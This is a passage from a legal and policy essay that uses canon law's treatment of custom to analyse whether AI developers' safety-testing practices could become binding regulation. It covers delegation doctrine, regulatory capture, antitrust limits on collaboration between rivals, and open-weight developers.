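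*Best Practice* (2026), the guidance NAAIMES completed in July, covers automated tests, which often use another language model as the grader. It tells outside evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, to check whether the leading models already score nearly full marks on it, and to compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

Its advice on comparing models would help regulators. Graders should hold every model to the same criteria, but evaluators may need different prompts for different models, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. If one institute asks a model biology questions in a plain format and it scores 40%, while another tries twenty formats and gets 65%, two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Under the guidance, evaluators should record each change and its effect, which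 would let the governments see why the results differ.

However, the document leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks. Red teaming, agent evaluations, expert assessments and human uplift studies are outside its scope, though it notes that much of its advice also applies to agents. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so a regulator that endorsed it would know how to run a set of questions properly but not what score should stop a release. The AI Security Institute expects the network to work on agents next.

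Most of the network's members also can't make law, but their guidance could help legislators interpret rules they already have. NAAIMES points out that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An official deciding whether a company's automated test meets that requirement could consult the guidance.

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a more ambitious mechanism to make national and international standards complementary, with common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. The United States would lead, but each country would keep its own legislator. The plan could therefore work without a world government, as long as countries agreed enough for a test in one to count in another.

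Earlier versions of the idea differed on what would keep countries in the arrangement. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with China as a possible member. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Losing access to the best models would be a real penalty, even if no legislator imposed it.

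That penalty works only on countries that need American models, and China builds its own. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust Washington to define standards for everyone. Allies also have reasons to doubt Washington. American export controls had forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models, which returned on the day Altman's article appeared. The White House's request to bypass the British institute became public three days after OpenAI's September proposal.

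A less ambitious solution is for several legislators to adopt the same text separately. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* describes how non-binding principles have spread this way. More than 40 countries have endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and parts of the EU's AI Act grew out of ethics guidelines from 2019. But a government risks little by endorsing a principle such as transparency, and much more by accepting a threshold that might keep its own leading company's model off the market. The EU also took five years to go from the guidelines to the Act, which is too slow for tests that stop being useful so quickly.

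### Are developers a community?

Canon 25 requires a community that can receive law, and frontier developers look more like the friends in Bunge's example who meet to pray than like a parish. No authority established them as a body, and unlike the friends, they lack a common purpose because they compete for customers. The Frontier Model Forum has members, but a developer can build an advanced model without joining.

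The best reply is that developers can receive law as a class, because a state can address law to any class it can define. California defines them by revenue and computing power, and the EU by computing power alone. But a class that can receive law can't necessarily form a custom. A parliament could pass a law for everyone born on a Tuesday, and those people would still have no customs as a group. Developers are somewhere between an arbitrary class like that and a community with its own customs. They read one another's system cards and have signed several of the same pledges, so the handful of leading American companies could plausibly develop a common practice. This is much less plausible for all the companies in the world that train large models.

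Binding newcomers to a custom they had no part in starting is a smaller problem than it seems. A family that moves into a parish has to keep the parish's fast, and this isn't obviously unfair if the family could find out about it beforehand. A company that trains its first frontier model in 2028 would be in the same position if a regulator had published the practice by then.

The comparison is harder to apply to open-weight developers, who publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Many of closed developers' practices depend on being able to correct a mistake after release by improving a filter or cutting off a user, which an open-weight developer can't do with copies other people already have. Testing a model with its refusals on also reveals little if users can remove them. A custom that closed developers formed for themselves could therefore be partly impossible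 for open-weight developers to follow, and too lax about testing before release.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues that safety requirements should cover only the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, and shouldn't become a policy against open weights "by another name". He says most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response, but he expects open models to approach today's frontier. Suppose a regulator in 2026 endorses a biological test for any model as capable as Mythos 5.1, and a small open-weight developer reaches that level two years later. A fixed threshold would bind the developer to a practice it never shared. A rule covering only the leading companies of 2028 would let the developer release its model untested, though the model could help a weapon-maker as much as Mythos 5.1 could.

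The fixed threshold is better for safety, but the justification for applying it to that developer is the model's danger, not custom. That danger is a reason for a legislature to require the test whether or not anyone already runs it.

### A regulator's borrowed powers

A regulator is more like a vicar general, the deputy who helps a bishop govern the diocese, than like the bishop himself. Under canon 135, a bishop can't delegate his power to legislate unless the law expressly permits it. A vicar general therefore can't normally turn a parish's custom into law, even if he knows the parish better than the bishop does. Similarly, a regulator can't make a testing practice legally binding by endorsing it unless the legislature has passed a statute that gives its endorsement that force.

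American constitutional law limits what such a statute could do. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and miners' representatives could together set maximum hours that other mines had to accept. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

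An act of Congress that required every developer to run whatever tests most developers run would probably be vulnerable under *Carter*, but one that let developers propose tests and an agency decide whether to require them would be much safer. This distinction closely resembles the canonists' view that people can supply the content of a rule but need a public authority to make it binding.

The agency may also need the power to change what companies propose. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body to write safety and drug rules for horse racing, subject to approval by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court held the arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022 because the FTC could check the rules against the statute but couldn't rewrite them. Congress gave the FTC that power the following month, and another appeals court then upheld the amended rulemaking process.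 By the same reasoning, an AI regulator that could only accept or refuse an industry's testing practices might have too little control over them.

The comparison is also limited when standards change after approval. When a federal agency incorporates an outside document into its regulations by reference, the government's publication rules restrict the reference to the edition the agency approved. Suppose an agency makes the third edition of an industry's biological test compulsory in January, and the test's designers fix a serious flaw in June. Companies must keep running the flawed edition until the agency amends its rule, which usually means publishing a draft and considering comments. The agency could avoid this by imposing a general duty to test and listing acceptable methods in guidance, as the nuclear regulator does, but then no company would have to use any particular method.

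These limits on delegation differ by country. The British Parliament can delegate the power to approve practices in almost any terms, and courts would mainly check that the regulator had stayed within them. The EU's Court of Justice has restricted the delegation of discretionary powers to outside bodies since *Meroni* (1958), so the EU has more reason to keep final decisions with the Commission. In Britain, careful drafting can mostly resolve the objection that a regulator isn't a legislator, while in the United States the objection affects which practices can become duties and how fast a regulator can update them.

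### When the approver knows less

A bishop can judge a local fast with little help, because he has fasted himself and can easily learn whatever else his parishioners know about it. A regulator judging a test for biological weapons needs access to the model, a lot of computing power and people who understand both biology and machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, and that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector.

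This creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Capture can happen without bribery if nearly everyone who can explain a test works for companies that want to pass it, because the regulator will mostly hear those companies' explanations. Developers are also drafting proposals for their own oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines OpenAI's framework of June 2026, under which an evaluator could test a model but not block its deployment.

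A regulator that approves only what the industry already does also lets companies choose which dangers it considers. Few frameworks cover manipulation, so a regulator that waited for a shared practice might never consider a test for it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public wouldn't trust a body that measured what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. A regulator can avoid this only if it can also write its own rules.

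The cost of a practice may burden smaller rivals most. If a test cost $5 million per release, a company with $20 billion in revenue and four releases a year would spend 0.1% of its revenue on testing, while a company with $50 million in revenue and one release would spend 10%. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, asked American competition authorities not to enable collaboration that lets large firms exclude smaller ones by abusing standard-setting. The firm has an obvious interest in the matter, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. Limiting the duty to dangerous models would spare most start-ups, though not one that had built a dangerous model cheaply.

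A regulator also gets some help from rivalry between companies, which a bishop doesn't get from a united parish. A company has good reason to point out flaws in a test that favours its competitor. Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's, and Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail testing. A regulator could use such disagreements to find the weak points in both proposals. It could also plant dangers to see whether a test finds them, without relying on the developer's account of the test. Neither method helps much against a fault that every developer shares and would like to ignore.

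### Agreements among rivals

Parishioners can meet after Mass and agree to keep a fast. Competing companies have to be more careful, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies are allowed to agree on technical standards, but they can also use a standard against a rival.

The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the engineering society's committee for boiler standards and helped arrange an official-looking letter implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Court held the society liable,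 although the society gained nothing from the scheme.

Evidence of a custom can also be evidence of an illegal agreement, which is the harder problem for the canonical model. American courts don't treat companies as conspirators merely because they behave alike, since each may have decided independently. A canonist, however, looks for a shared intention to be bound as well as similar behaviour. If five developers announce that none of them will release a model until an outsider has tested it for thirty days, they give a regulator good evidence of that intention, but they also give a competition lawyer evidence that they agreed to delay their products.

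A lawsuit already uses public statements in this way. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow improvements to their products. According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

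The suit concerns a slowdown, not testing, and the plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. An agreement on how to measure biological knowledge would be far easier to defend, because each company could still decide what to release and when. Adding a waiting period brings the agreement closer to what the plaintiffs allege, and good motives might not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

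Developers have little official guidance on what collaboration antitrust law allows. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not released a draft, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No final text seems to have appeared since. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include clear safe harbours in the replacement for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

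An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration to requests for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Critics of large technology companies agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

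Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for joint safety testing. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Most of the unnamed experts surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described.

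Such a letter resembles special approval, but it makes nothing compulsory, and it doesn't stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing.

A practice can also spread without any agreement among developers. Each can read its rivals' system cards, decide for itself that a test is worth running, and ask the government to require it. Parishioners often pick up a custom in a similar way, by watching their neighbours. The regulator would then create the duty, so the companies wouldn't need to promise each other anything. The consumers stress in their complaint that no agency compelled the alleged slowdown, which suggests that the companies' position would be much stronger if one had.

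The approval would have to be genuine, however. In 2015 the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina board, controlled by practising dentists, that had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board claimed the state's immunity from federal competition law. The Court rejected the claim because the state hadn't actively supervised the decision, which would have required it to review the substance and have the power to veto or change it. That case concerned state boards, but it suggests that officials' silence may not be enough to protect an industry's rules from competition law. Competition law is therefore a stronger reason to require express approval than to reject the canonical model as a whole.

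### A free people or a subject one

Aquinas held that a free people's custom makes law by itself, while a subject people's custom makes law only if its rulers tolerate it. AI developers sometimes look like a free people. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing risks, and that OpenAI will work on industry standards with or without government support. But he calls the present arrangement "private governance" and wants democratically accountable standards to replace it, so he isn't claiming a right to govern.

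A free people, in Aquinas's sense, has the authority to make law for itself. Companies don't acquire that authority just because a parliament hasn't passed a law. Safety tests mostly protect people who have never trained a model, so even if all developers agreed, they would be deciding how much risk other people should bear. In a democracy the free people is the whole electorate, and developers are a very small part of it. They are subjects for this purpose in the United States, the EU and Britain, and their practices need approval from the public's representatives, or from someone those representatives have authorised, to become binding.

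Chinese developers are subjects too, but their government doesn't answer to voters in the same way. Pasqua describes its approach to AI as centralised and top-down, with binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023. If Congress does nothing about a testing practice for five years, its members may approve of it, or they may have failed to agree on a bill. Chinese officials can act more quickly, so five years of toleration by them would be somewhat better evidence that they accept a practice. But companies under that much control may be following the practice to please officials, in which case their compliance is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

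Aquinas's division does not cover the world's AI developers as a group. They have no authority to make law and no single ruler who could tolerate their practices. If Anthropic and DeepSeek ran the same biological test at every release for ten years, the test could become law in both the United States and China only if each government approved it separately, and either could withdraw its approval without asking the other.
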